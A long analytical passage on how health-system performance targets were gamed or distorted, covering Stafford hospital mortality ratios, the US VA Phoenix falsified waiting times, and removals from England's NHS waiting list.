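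The estimates of excess deaths depend on standardised mortality ratios. The ratio is the number of patients who died, divided by the number expected to die and multiplied by 100, so a hospital with as many deaths as expected scores 100. Analysts calculate the expected number by adding up each patient's risk of dying, which they estimate from national figures for people with the same diagnosis, age, sex, other illnesses, level of deprivation and type of admission. A patient with a 10% risk adds 0.1 to the expected number.

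The Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, which calculates the best-known version, counted 2,695 deaths at the trust from 2005–06 to 2007–08, compared with an expected 2,203. The excess was 492 deaths, with a margin of error from 391 to 595, and the ratio was about 122. (The inquiry's table misprints the ratio as 112.3.)

The figure of 492 compares deaths at Stafford with the national average, and doesn't show that bad care killed 492 people. However good care is across the country, many hospitals will have more deaths than expected in any year. A hospital that scores 100, the national average, may also have avoidable deaths. Brian Jarman, the head of the unit, told the inquiry that only careful study of individual case notes could show which deaths were avoidable. Even that would often have failed at Stafford, because many of the patients who died had no post-mortem.

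The origin of the range from 400 to 1,200 is less clear. Jarman said his unit had not produced it and he did not know how it had been calculated. David Shahian and Sharon-Lise Normand, two foreign experts Francis consulted, thought it came from the margins of error around the regulator's own ratios. Francis found that a draft of the regulator's report had given a single figure of 800, which the regulator removed for fear of misleading people.

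These accounts may be consistent. The regulator's ratio for emergency patients varied between 127 and 145 over the three years, and about 1,000 of these patients died each year, which implies roughly 640 to 930 more deaths than expected over the period. 800 is near the middle of that range, and 400 to 1,200 could be a wide margin of error around it. The Dr Foster Unit's figure of 1,197 looks like the upper figure of 1,200, but it covers the 12 years from 1996.

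The trust blamed coding, the clerical work of turning medical notes into standard codes. If clerks leave out a patient's other illnesses, the patient appears healthier than they really were, so the expected number of deaths falls and the ratio rises. The trust had some grounds for this explanation. One consultant told the inquiry that an internal audit had found about a quarter of patients wrongly coded, and Jarman said hospitals attributed more than half of all mortality alerts to data problems.

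But Stafford's crude death rates, which depend much less on coding, were also high. In 2007–08, 8.1% of its adult emergency patients died, compared with 5.3% nationally. The rate was higher both for patients under 75 (3.5% against 2.3%) and for those 75 and over (16.0% against 11.9%), so an older population does not explain the difference. Shahian and Normand thought it unlikely that coding explained all the excess. Francis concluded that the figures had made an urgent investigation of care necessary, but that it was misleading to use them to calculate how many deaths poor care had caused.

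Coding can also lower the ratio, and the code for palliative care has an especially large effect because patients who receive such care are expected to die. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 deaths when 800 were expected, a ratio of 125. It then adds the palliative code to the records of 200 patients, which raises their average estimated risk of death from 20% to 70% and their expected deaths from 40 to 140. The hospital's total expected deaths rise to 900 and its ratio falls to 111, although nobody's care has changed.

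If those patients were already dying when they arrived, the new ratio is fairer than the old one. But a patient dying because of a mistake in hospital could get the same code, and the ratio would then hide the mistake. National Health Executive's *NHS performance management putting standards of care at risk* describes an analysis by Dr Foster that found "huge" variation between English hospitals in how many patients had the code, and a continuing rise. That much variation probably reflects different coding habits as well as different patients.

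There is no good evidence on how far palliative coding affected Stafford's own ratio. The ratio fell to 89.6 in 2008–09, which was better than average. The new chief executive suggested that it fell because the hospital was coding better, no longer treated strokes or heart attacks, and had improved its emergency care. He admitted he had no evidence for any of these explanations.

### A model of measured and unmeasured work

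In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that helps explain why a hospital might neglect care that nobody measures, even if its staff care about patients. In the model, a worker divides their time between two tasks, and their employer can measure only one. Rewarding the measured task discourages work on the other, because the worker could have spent that time earning the reward.

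In a simplified example with invented numbers, a hospital team has ten hours to divide between moving patients through quickly, which the hospital measures, and basic nursing, which it does not. The first hour on either task is worth 10 points to patients, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. With no reward, a team that cares only about patients spends five hours on each.

Now the hospital offers a reward that the team values at 4 points for each hour spent on speed. A sixth hour of speed is worth 9 to the team (5 for the patients plus the reward), while the fifth hour of nursing is worth 6, so the team moves that hour from nursing to speed. It stops at seven hours of speed, because an eighth would be worth 7 and would replace the third hour of nursing, which is worth 8.

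| Reward per hour of speed | Hours on speed | Hours on nursing | Benefit from speed | Benefit from nursing | Total benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 54 | 10 | 64 |

A manager who sees only the benefit from speed will think that the larger reward worked better.

The example starts from the ideal division of time, so any reward for speed makes things worse. If the team had been spending only three hours on speed, a small reward would have helped. English emergency departments may have been in that position before the four-hour target. The result also depends on the two tasks competing, but extra nurses who assess patients on arrival can make a department both faster and safer.

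Employers can respond by weakening the reward or by giving the two tasks to different people. In Bevan and Hood's summary of the model, the distortion remains whether employers use a few good measures or a larger set of poor ones.

The cancelled follow-ups at Bristol Eye Hospital are an almost pure case of neglecting unmeasured care, because new and returning patients needed the same doctors and appointment slots.

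Stafford also had fewer staff. Suppose the team must spend seven of its ten hours on speed to meet a target, and the hospital then cuts the ten hours to eight. Nursing falls from three hours to one, and the total benefit to patients falls by 17 points, from 76 to 59. Without the target, the team would have split its time evenly between speed and nursing, and the same cut would have lowered the total by 12 points, from 80 to 68.

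### Whether targets caused the failure

Targets caused the bad care at Stafford only if they changed what people there did, those changes led to it, and care would probably have been acceptable without the targets.

The targets changed how both staff and the board worked. Doctors and nurses in the emergency department organised their work around the four-hour limit. A retired health department official who investigated the chief executive found that finance and targets took up far more of the board's agenda than clinical issues. Complaints about unfed patients and unanswered call bells reached the board under headings such as "communication". Francis rejected the charge that the directors were duplicitous and thought they had acted in good faith.

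Waiting-time targets are harder to blame for the care on the wards, because a hospital gains nothing on the four-hour measure by leaving someone in soiled sheets. The more direct cause was a shortage of nurses, whose numbers the trust had cut to save money. But the trust had planned for a specific surplus, and it needed sound finances to gain foundation status. If that surplus counts as a target, the case against targets is much stronger. Even so, the trust had often run deficits before and would have had to save money somehow. Francis accepted that there may have been no alternative to staff cuts, though he criticised the board for not examining whether they were safe.

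Some of the trust's problems predated the cuts of 2006–07. In 2002 the previous regulator had reported that the trust lacked effective systems for checking the quality of its care. Most consultants kept their distance from management, and the trust was reluctant to discipline staff for poor conduct. Its mortality ratio was already 109 in 1997–98, before the star ratings existed, and reached 126 in 2003–04, before the board applied for foundation status. The ratio rose most in the first years of the star ratings, so these figures don't rule out the targets as a cause, but they do suggest that the cuts made an existing problem worse.

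Every acute hospital in England worked under the same four-hour limit, so the limit alone cannot explain why Stafford did so much worse. Most of the others are not known to have failed like this, but the difference may be one of degree. Francis declined to say whether Stafford was unique, and the Healthcare Commission had found poor care on general wards at other trusts it investigated. Stafford had fewer staff than most, weak checks on quality and little contact with neighbouring hospitals. The same limit can do more harm where there are fewer nurses, as the model would predict.

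Targets were therefore probably one cause among several, and not the largest. In his second report, in 2013, Francis similarly attributed the tolerance of poor standards partly to putting waiting-time targets, financial balance and foundation status ahead of acceptable care.

Official ratings also helped hide the failure from outsiders. The local NHS body that paid for Stafford's services focused on patient numbers and cost, and judged quality partly by the national regulator's annual ratings. In October 2007 the regulator rated the trust "good to fair". Four months later Monitor, which oversaw foundation trusts, approved its application to become one. When people raised concerns, the trust often pointed to its ratings.

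Yet other statistics led the regulator to Stafford. It received 11 alerts about high death rates there, an unprecedented number, four of them after its investigation had begun. Local people were also complaining, led by Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital. The regulator asked the trust for an explanation, judged its answer about coding inadequate, and sent people to look at the wards.

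## Falsified waiting times at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national network of hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Its schedulers across the country entered false dates for years, a wider practice than at Stafford, where staff falsified waiting times in a single emergency department. The VA's false records became a national scandal in 2014, after a whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans had died waiting for appointments at the VA hospital in Phoenix, Arizona.

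### The 14-day goal

In 1995 the VA set a goal of seeing patients within 30 days, which it later shortened to 14. The results counted towards managers' annual appraisals, which affected their pay. Sharon Helman, the director at Phoenix, made faster access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal" for 2013, and managers put up posters showing how each clinic was doing. In her self-assessment for that year she claimed that half of new patients now had a primary care appointment within 14 days. She received a 1.5% pay rise, to $172,449, and a bonus of $8,495. These details come from *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the final report on Phoenix by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG).

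The Phoenix hospital did not have enough appointments to meet the goal. It counted 2,700 new patients waiting for primary care in the 2012 fiscal year. In July 2012, Helman told a colleague that waits in some clinics had reached a year. The number of veterans in the area was growing, and the hospital had no land to expand on. The Veterans Health Administration, the VA's medical arm, later concluded in an audit that the 14-day target was "simply not attainable" and that imposing it before working out what resources it would need was a failure of leadership.

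The hospital was also short of clerks. It lost about 23 in the autumn of 2013, and for a month at the end of that year nobody worked on the waiting list, although doctors had open appointments.

### How schedulers shortened the recorded wait

For returning patients, the VA counted the wait from a "desired date", the day the patient or the doctor wanted the appointment. That way, a patient whose doctor wanted to see them again in six months was not counted as waiting during those six months. The scheduler was supposed to ask the veteran for the first day they would like to come in, enter that day, and then look for the nearest free appointment.

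Many schedulers did this in reverse:

1. They looked up the next free appointment.
2. They asked the veteran whether that day would do.
3. They left the booking program and started again.
4. They entered the day of the free appointment as the desired date.

The recorded wait was then zero. If a scheduler entered the true date, a wait of more than 14 days appeared on a daily report, and some supervisors told staff to "fix" those entries. Schedulers could do so by booking over the old appointment, keeping the same day and time but entering a later desired date. The system did not record a cancellation.

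A new patient's recorded wait began when a scheduler created an appointment or added the patient to the official electronic waiting list. Phoenix staff often did neither for weeks, which kept patients out of the count without anyone having to enter a false date. From about February 2013, when a new patient phoned the hospital's helpline, staff printed the caller's details and left the page for someone else to pick up. Some schedulers kept pages in their desks for days or weeks, and one collected them for two to three months. Staff destroyed the pages after entering the names, so inspectors could not work out how long those patients had waited.

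Suppose a veteran phones on 1 March and asks for the earliest appointment. The page with his request sits in a drawer until 3 June, when a scheduler books him for 13 June. At that visit, the doctor asks to see him again in four weeks, on 11 July. The first free appointment is on 29 August, and the scheduler enters that as the desired date.

| | First visit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Date wanted | 1 March | 11 July |
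| Date from which the VA counted | 3 June | 29 August |
| Date of the appointment | 13 June | 29 August |
| True wait | 104 days | 49 days |
| Recorded wait | 10 days | 0 days |

The veteran has waited 153 days for two appointments. The VA has recorded ten, and both visits count as meeting the 14-day goal.

The goal could also make veterans wait longer. In February 2014 Christopher Burke, the head of primary care at Phoenix, noticed that doctors had many empty appointments between one and three months ahead, while more than 1,000 new patients sat on the electronic list. He asked whether clerks had orders not to book anyone more than 14 days ahead, and was told they did not. But one scheduler later told investigators that she had that order, and left veterans on the list until an appointment came up within two weeks. The share of new patients seen within 14 days had also recently fallen from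 50% to 35%. Burke said this was because clerks had become more efficient at taking people off the list, so they were filling later appointments as well.

### What inspectors found at Phoenix

The VA OIG published its first findings in May 2014 in *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*. Its inspectors randomly sampled 226 new patients who had completed a first primary care appointment in the 2013 fiscal year. According to VA data, these veterans had waited 24 days on average, and 43% had waited more than 14 days. The inspectors counted from the earliest sign that each veteran had asked for care and found an average wait of 115 days, with 84% waiting more than 14 days. At least a quarter of these patients had received some care from the hospital in the meantime, for example in its emergency department.

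Most of the gap between 24 and 115 days, the best-known figures from the scandal, came from delays before anyone created the appointment, mainly because staff had held back or lost requests. The gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of false desired dates. A better one is the difference between Helman's claim that 86% of all primary care patients were seen within seven days of their desired date and the OIG's estimate, from another sample, that the true share was about 59%.

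The hospital recorded a wait of zero for 66% of returning patients' primary care appointments. Some of those zeros were probably accurate, since a patient who books months ahead can often have the day they want. But when inspectors asked 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors how they chose the desired date, 30 said they based it on what was available.

The sample also left out everyone who was still waiting. The official list held about 1,400 veterans in April 2014, and the inspectors found another 1,700 who wanted a primary care appointment but were not on it. Of these, about 1,100 had asked for an appointment when they enrolled, 400 had phoned the helpline, and 200 had a referral from another part of the hospital. The day after the OIG published these findings, the hospital asked another part of the VA to contact veterans who were waiting for care. Of the 2,881 people it set out to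 reach, 11 needed crisis or emergency help, and 146 asked for an appointment within a week. By August the inspectors had counted more than 3,500 veterans missing from the official list.

At least one error that made the figures look better was probably accidental. National data showed fewer than 300 veterans on the Phoenix list instead of 1,400 because one faulty entry had stopped the hospital's computer from sending the rest. A technician who traced the fault thought it unlikely that anyone had caused it on purpose.

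Some of the hospital's gains were real. In late 2012 it divided 2,501 distant appointments among 43 doctors and other clinicians so that patients could come in sooner. The typical delay before a new patient could be booked fell from 231 days to about 129, according to the hospital's figures. But by March 2014, 544 of the 2,501 patients had still not had a primary care appointment. The later fall in the delay, from 111 days to about 18, happened while schedulers were holding requests back.

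### The nationwide audit

In May and June 2014 the Veterans Health Administration audited scheduling at 731 facilities across the country. Of the scheduling staff interviewed, 13% said someone had instructed them to enter a desired date other than the one the veteran had asked for. The auditors found at least one such case at 76% of facilities. They also found that 8% of staff kept waiting lists outside the official system, with at least one case at 70% of facilities.

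One scheduler's answer could put a whole facility in the 76%, so the 13% figure better indicates how common the instructions were. It may still be too low, because staff were admitting misconduct to their own employer. The audit also lacked independent verification, among other weaknesses. But the OIG had separately opened investigations at 93 sites by August 2014, and these confirmed that manipulation was widespread.

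### The disputed deaths

The whistleblower did not give the OIG the names of the 40 veterans said to have died. Inspectors used the hospital's records to identify 40 patients who died while on the electronic list between April 2013 and April 2014. They then reviewed the records of 3,409 patients, including those 40.

The final report identifies 28 cases of clinically significant delays linked to scheduling or access to care, and six of these patients had died. It identifies another 17 cases of poor care unrelated to waiting, and 14 of those patients had died. The report describes these lapses as unacceptable, but the investigators were "unable to conclusively assert that the absence of timely quality care caused the deaths".

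Members of the House Veterans' Affairs Committee challenged this wording at a hearing in September 2014. They asked whether the VA had pressed for the sentence, which was not in the draft that the OIG had sent the department for comment. Richard Griffin, the acting inspector general, denied that it had, but under questioning his office accepted that delays had contributed to some deaths.

These two positions are compatible. A delay can make a death more likely even if no one can prove that the patient would have lived without it. A patient could also die while on the waiting list for reasons that had little to do with the wait. The report gives the example of someone who was waiting for a primary care doctor but already seeing a VA cardiologist.

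One case shows how hard it can be to tell whether delayed care shortened a patient's life. A veteran left the hospital on 28 September 2013, and an emergency doctor asked for him to have a follow-up appointment within a week. He died on 30 November, and a scheduler called his family on 6 December to arrange the visit. The family believed that earlier care would have prolonged his life, but a senior doctor wrote to colleagues that it might not have made a difference.

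The evidence does not support the claim that waiting killed 40 veterans at Phoenix, but the OIG did not find that the delays were harmless either.

### Who knew and who gave the orders

The OIG also ran a criminal investigation with the FBI. The OIG's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017) reports the findings, which draw on interviews with 237 current and former employees and about a million emails and other files.

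Investigators identified 13 schedulers who had knowingly changed desired dates, all of whom said supervisors had told them to. The schedulers named six supervisors. One had since died, and the other five denied deliberately giving such instructions. One scheduler said her supervisor had warned her that she was on a "hit list" of staff with waits over 14 days. Another said he received a verbal warning after he stopped changing dates.

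Two of the supervisors may have honestly misunderstood the rules. They said that if a veteran turned down several early appointments and accepted one 25 days away, it was unfair to record a 25-day wait, so they told staff to change the desired date. This broke the rules, but one of them said she also told staff to leave a long wait unchanged if nothing earlier had been free, because the hospital needed accurate figures to get more resources. Only about 53% of primary care schedulers had completed the compulsory training by May 2014, so some of the 30 staff who told inspectors that they based the desired date on availability probably did not know it was wrong.

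In November 2012, two heads of department told specialists to choose an exact date for each follow-up, and to choose another date if no appointment was free within two weeks of the first. Under that rule, a clinic could hardly miss the target. "The metric has to be met", one of them wrote. The other later told investigators that if he had thought of the rule as gaming, he would never have emailed the whole department about it.

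The investigators found no evidence that senior managers had planned or ordered the manipulation, and no secret list for hiding patients. But in 2014 VA OIG had found that executives at Phoenix knew their staff were using improper scheduling practices. Reviews by the regional office had criticised the hospital's scheduling in January 2012 and May 2013. Both findings can be true, because staff may cheat without being ordered to if their managers want a good number and do not ask how they get it.

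Bonuses probably contributed less to the pressure than early headlines suggested. Access to care made up roughly 10% of the director's rating in 2012 and 8% in 2013, and according to the 2017 summary, waiting times played a "minimal role" in managers' appraisals and bonuses. Schedulers were more immediately concerned with a daily list of their own late appointments and a supervisor who wanted it shorter.

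### Why 18 earlier reports did not stop it

Between 2005 and May 2014 the VA's Office of Inspector General published 18 reports on waits and scheduling problems at the VA. In the first, published in July 2005, it warned that electronic waiting lists across the country could be missing as many as 10,000 veterans. In 2007 inspectors checked 300 referrals and found more than 180 veterans who should have been on a waiting list but weren't. The Veterans Health Administration disagreed and attributed the unexplained differences to patients' preferences. In 2008 it rejected all nine recommendations in a report on manipulated waits in one region.

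By 2010 headquarters knew about the problem. That April a senior official, William Schoenhard, sent every regional director a memo on scheduling practices that he said were sometimes called "gaming strategies". In one of them, schedulers found an available date, left the booking program, then went back in and entered that date as the one the patient wanted. The memo explained how to detect this by comparing the entry with the doctor's notes. Schoenhard wrote that the VA would not tolerate such practices.

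The main safeguard that followed, from 2010, required each director to certify every year that the hospital was following the scheduling rules. Phoenix certified that its schedulers checked the list of newly enrolled patients every day, but investigators later found that it did not use that list to book appointments. The regional office did not check the certification. In May 2013 headquarters waived the requirement for that year, after directors objected that the OIG might later find their answers inaccurate.

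The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) could expose false figures but could not discipline anyone or provide more appointments. The people who had to act on its reports were often responsible for the figures it criticised, and had little to gain by correcting them. A hospital that reported its waits accurately would have missed the target and still been short of doctors. The VA also kept reporting success. It said that 95% of new mental health patients in 2011 had a full evaluation within 14 days, but the OIG calculated 49% from the same information.

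Evidence of false dates was not new, but the 2014 reports had more effect, largely because the allegation of 40 deaths had drawn national attention.

### What changed after 2014

Eric Shinseki, the secretary of veterans affairs, resigned two days after the interim report. His acting successor removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts, and the VA took back Helman's pay rise and bonus. It dismissed her in November 2014. A judge upheld the dismissal because she had accepted improper gifts, but did not find that the VA had proved its case against her over the waiting times.

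The Veterans Access, Choice, and Accountability Act became law in August 2014. It let veterans see private doctors at the VA's expense if they faced a wait of more than 30 days or lived more than 40 miles from a VA facility. It also barred the VA from using waiting times to decide managers' bonuses. The limit for primary and mental health care is now 20 days or a 30-minute drive, according to Military Times' *Majority of VA mental health visits are timely but referrals lag* (2026).

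These rules let patients go elsewhere when the VA is slow, but they also make false dates more harmful, because a veteran may lose that right if a scheduler records a 40-day wait as zero. False dates continued after the scandal. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that scheduling problems still affected the reliability of waiting-time data, as quoted in Townhall's *GAO Report* (2016).

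More recent audits have concentrated on delays. VA OIG's *Audit of Consult Timeliness for VA and Community Care* examined referrals from the last three months of 2024 and found that 51% of those within the VA, and 49% of those to outside providers, missed the standard for how soon the veteran should receive care. The same problems persisted in January 2026. These results probably rest on dates that VA staff entered. If so, they are mildly reassuring about the data, because schedulers who routinely reset waits to zero would not produce so many late cases. But the audit was not designed to test whether the dates were true.

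Congressional Democrats and some VA employees have challenged the department's reported average waits for mental health appointments, which it put at under six days for established patients and 19 days for new ones in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Government Executive (2026). The average for new patients is just under the 20-day limit, but that alone is not evidence of gaming, because an average does not show whether individual waits cluster below the limit.

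The VA's records of what happens before a booking also still have gaps. At Phoenix, many of the hidden waits began with a phone call. VA OIG (2026) reviewed calls about specialist care and found that 13 of 15 hospitals lacked key data, such as how long callers waited and how many hung up before anyone answered. Seven of the 13 had no plans to address the findings.

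## Removing patients from the English waiting list

In December 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists. Accountancy Age's *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001) quotes the auditors as calling this "a major breach of public trust". According to a table that the health minister John Hutton (2002) gave to Parliament, the adjustments lasted about five months at Stoke Mandeville and ran from 1996 to November 2000 at St Bartholomew's and The London. Five of the nine cases were discovered only after pressure from outsiders, according to Bevan and Hood.

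The National Audit Office's *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists* recommended a closer look at trusts where more than 10% of patients had been suspended (temporarily left out of the count) and more than 2% had waited over a year. Thirteen trusts met both conditions. The auditors also wanted trusts to stop using confidentiality clauses in severance deals and to share job applicants' full employment histories, presumably because managers had been able to leave quietly and start again elsewhere. Hutton told MPs that the government responded by commissioning the Audit Commission's 2002 spot checks.

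The current dispute in England is about removals from the waiting list that the rules allow and the government has paid for. Schedulers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs entered false dates, but an English hospital can shorten its list through these removals without doing so.

### The 18-week standard

For planned care, the clock starts when a GP or another professional refers a patient for treatment led by a consultant (a senior hospital doctor). It stops when the first treatment begins, when the patient or doctor decides against treatment or opts for active monitoring (watching a condition without treating it for now), or when the patient dies. NHS England calls each wait a pathway, and one patient can be on several. NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026) reports 7.1 million open pathways at the end of that month, for about 6.0 million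 people.

Since 2010, patients have had a right to start treatment within 18 weeks, and since 2012 the law has required the NHS to achieve this for at least 92% of them, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Treatment waiting times*. The remaining 8% allows for people who choose to wait, miss appointments or are not yet well enough for treatment. The NHS has not met the standard since 2016. The government has promised to meet it again by 2029, with an interim target of 65% for March 2026.

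Until 2015, separate standards applied to patients whose waits had ended. Of the patients a hospital admitted for treatment, 90% had to have waited no more than 18 weeks, so treating someone who had already waited 20 weeks counted against the hospital. NHS England dropped those standards and kept the one for patients still waiting. Treating the 20-week patient now improves the hospital's figure, which is a better incentive, but taking that patient off the list untreated improves it just as much.

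Suppose a hospital has 1,000 people on its list and 626 have waited less than 18 weeks. That is 62.6%, the national figure for February 2026. If the hospital removes 37 of the 374 who have waited longer, without treating them, 626 of the remaining 963 are within the limit, which is 65%.

### How a list shrinks without more treatment

A waiting list gets shorter when more pathways leave it than join it, whatever the reason for leaving. Hospitals report most departures as completed pathways. NHS England calls the rest unreported removals and works them out by subtraction:

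Unreported removals = opening list + clock starts − completed pathways − closing list

The opening list for March 2026 comes from NHS England (2026). The closing list comes from *Trust the Evidence*, a newsletter critical of the NHS's approach, whose figure is slightly more precise than the one in the official summary.

| | Pathways |
|---|---|
| List at the end of February | about 7,200,000 |
| Plus clock starts in March | 1,953,170 |
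| Minus completed pathways in March | 1,711,407 |
| Expected list at the end of March | about 7,442,000 |
| Minus reported list at the end of March | about 7,110,000 |
| Unreported removals | about 332,000 |

The list sizes are rounded, so the true number could be from about 280,000 to 390,000. It was probably in the upper part of that range, because The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* put the figure for November 2025 at about 346,300, and March was reportedly a record.

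A number calculated by subtraction includes everything the other numbers miss, and much of it is harmless. Hospitals must submit each month's data by the 13th working day of the next month. If a clerk discovers in May that a patient had surgery in March, the patient comes off the list, but the surgery won't appear among completed pathways unless the hospital revises its old figures. Missed first appointments, duplicate entries and referrals to hospitals that don't offer the procedure may also lead to removals that aren't counted as completed pathways.

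More worryingly, some patients may disappear from the official list, or never reach it, without anyone having decided to remove them. Georgia Watson and Liz Fisher describe how this could happen in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025), an analysis for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. When a hospital has no appointment to offer, some referrals go onto a holding list in the booking system, which deletes them after 180 days if nobody acts. Hospitals are supposed to include these patients in their waiting-list returns but don't always do so.

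Not all completed pathways end in treatment either. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* says only 50% of the completed pathways reported in 2025 ended because treatment had started, while 29% ended with a decision not to treat. Hospitals also removed 77,874 pathways that year because the patient had died before treatment. The cause of death is unknown and was often unrelated to the condition the patient was waiting to have treated. Hospitals had to take those entries off the list, but removing them did not mean the NHS had provided more care.

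### The £33 payment

The NHS uses the term "validation" for checking a waiting list and removing entries that should not be there. Staff may look for duplicates, ask patients whether they still want treatment, or have a clinician review the case. In *The NHS's Waiting List Purge*, *Trust the Evidence* published one hospital's letter warning patients that if they do not reply, the hospital may remove them "following clinical review" and refer them back to their GP. National guidance says a clinician must agree before this happens, and the patient and GP must both get a letter.

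In 2025–26 NHS England paid for extra validation. The health minister Karin Smyth (2026), in *Surgery: Waiting Lists*, told Parliament that the rate was £33 for each clock stop above a baseline agreed with the hospital. The payments totalled £32,535,000, which would cover about 986,000 clock stops at that rate. According to *Trust the Evidence*'s *Waiting times*, the Shrewsbury and Telford trust removed 14,148 patients and received more than £460,000.

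The scheme paid hospitals £33 for each clock stop above a baseline. A hospital with a baseline of 10,000 clock stops that recorded 10,500 would have received £16,500 for the extra 500. Some press reports made the scheme sound cruder than it was. LBC, a radio station, said that hospitals received £33 for every patient they took off the list in this way.

But the critics have a point about removals above the baseline. The hospital earned the same £33 for deleting a duplicate as for removing someone who had not answered a letter, and nothing for confirming that a patient still needed the operation. People who don't reply may have recovered or gone private, but they may also have moved house, be too ill to deal with letters or have trouble reading.

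Patients who need care would more plausibly lose their places through a hurried review of hundreds of non-replies than through deliberate removal. It seems unlikely that many doctors would knowingly drop them so that their hospital could collect £33. The clinical check is meant to prevent mistakes in the review, but the government has not published figures on how often it fails.

### How much of the fall came from removals

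The waiting list fell by 312,463 pathways in the year to March 2026. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, attributed a sharp drop in November 2025 to "record investment and modernisation" and the work of staff. Watson and Fisher had already questioned that kind of explanation in August 2025. Hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals in May 2025 and only 88 in March 2026, so the list should have been growing.

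*NHS: Waiting Lists* (Smyth, 2026) reports that 21.8 million pathways left the list in 2025–26, of which 18.6 million were completed and 3.18 million were unreported removals. Without the unreported removals, the list would have grown by nearly 2.9 million, but this comparison exaggerates their importance because millions occur every year and many are treatments that hospitals recorded late.

A fairer measure is the increase in unreported removals over their usual level. Watson and Fisher calculated that these removals averaged 244,578 a month over the previous two years, or about 2.93 million a year. The total for 2025–26 was about 245,000 higher. If unreported removals had stayed at the earlier average and nothing else had changed, the list would have fallen by only about 67,000.

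By this measure, extra removals account for more than three-quarters of the fall. Other comparisons give a smaller share. Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* compares the government's first 18 months, when there were 4.6 million unreported removals, with the 18 months before, when there were 4.3 million.

Neither estimate isolates validation. If a hospital validates an entry and records the result on time, the removal counts as a completed pathway. Completed pathways rose by 2.8% in 2025–26, or roughly 500,000, to a record high. The scheme had enough money to pay for nearly a million clock stops, so some of that total may reflect validation rather than treatment. The government's only estimate covers a validation drive between April and June 2025, when it thinks there were about 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier.

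The share of patients within the 18-week limit rose by 5.5 percentage points over the year, and 2.7 of those points came in March, the final month. The March rise, from 62.6% to 65.3%, took the NHS past its 65% target. HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reports experts' view that a record rise in unreported removals drove the "majority of the improvement" that month.

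There is less agreement about what caused the November fall in the list. Some also attributed it to validation, but Gooroo's *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall*, an analysis of waiting-time data, concludes that unreported removals were not particularly high then. This is hard to reconcile with The Independent's report of a rise from about 264,000 in October to 346,300 in November. Gooroo warns that the data are too poor for firm conclusions.

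The list has since grown again. COVER's *NHS wait list sees third consecutive monthly increase* (2026) puts it at 7.38 million in September 2026, about 270,000 more than six months earlier. Yet the 18-week figure has held up at almost 66%, according to NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*.

New referrals automatically raise the percentage of patients within 18 weeks, because everyone who has just joined the list is within that limit. A surge in referrals could therefore stop the percentage from slipping back even if the March figure reflected only a temporary tidy-up of the list. NHS England reports record referrals and attributes the demand to easier access to GPs. Some of the new arrivals could also be patients who were removed earlier and had to start again with a new clock. Meanwhile, the number of waits over a year rose from 94,406 in March to 113,339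 in August, according to NHS data in LBC's *NHS waiting list hits 7.37million despite record treatment levels*.

### NHS England's defence

NHS England points out that unreported removals began long before the £33 payment. They averaged 17% of all removals from October 2015 until the pandemic, or 281,000 a month, and have averaged 14% since 2021. The number of unreported removals in March 2026 was a record, partly because many more patients now move on and off the list, but their share of all removals was probably only 17% or 18%.

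It also argues that these removals look much like completed pathways. Its analysts linked waiting-list entries to hospital records and found that at least 73% of the unreported removals in 2025 involved outpatient or inpatient activity, compared with at least 87% of completed pathways. Both figures are minimums, because the analysis left out scans and could not match every appointment to a pathway. Where hospitals gave a reason for an unreported removal, 49% of removals were for patients who had started treatment, almost the same share as for completed pathways. Another 11% were for patients who had missed their first appointment.

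This is good evidence that unreported removals are not mostly patients removed without receiving care, but weaker evidence that hospitals rarely remove people who still need treatment. "Activity" could be a single appointment with a consultant who then listed the patient for surgery. Hospitals gave a usable reason for only 113,000 removals in 2025, roughly 4% of a year's total, and the hospitals that record reasons may also take more care over removals. The 27% with no activity found would come to about 860,000 pathways a year. Most may have an innocent explanation, but even a small proportion of mistakes would affect thousands of people.

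Ministers have sometimes claimed more than these data support. In June 2026, one minister told MPs that more than 85% of removals resulted from patient care. That figure is the share of removals that hospitals reported as completed pathways, and only about half of those pathways ended because treatment had started.

### Separating cleaning from gaming

Stuart Andrew (2026), the Conservative shadow health secretary, included that exchange in a list of 26 parliamentary questions and interventions that he sent to the statistics regulator in June 2026. By his count, eight received no substantive answer, 14 received a partial one and four were answered. As an opposition politician, Andrew has an interest in making the government look evasive, and what counts as a partial answer is partly his judgement. But the list includes questions from Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs, as well as the government's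 admission that it does not centrally hold the number of pathways removed through validation.

The regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, agreed with much of his complaint. It replied that the published statistics do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those removed without treatment, or show how many later return to a list. It wants NHS England and the health department to publish more about why pathways end. It did not find that anyone had manipulated the figures, and in its earlier review, *NHS England's Referral to Treatment RTT* (2026), it had let the statistics keep their official accreditation.

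NHS England now publishes the number of unreported removals each month. In *Referral to Treatment (RTT) Waiting Times Statistics*, it also promised a nine-week effort in summer and autumn 2026 to improve the data, with a closer analysis of the reasons for removal. It does not appear to have published the results by mid-November.

It would help to have a reason for every removal, but hospitals would supply those reasons themselves. A better test would be to count how many removed patients are referred again for the same condition within, say, six months. NHS England could probably do this, because it has already linked waiting-list entries to hospital records. If hospitals are only removing entries that no longer belong on the list, patients removed after a paid check should be referred again no more often than similar patients whose pathways ended in the usual way.

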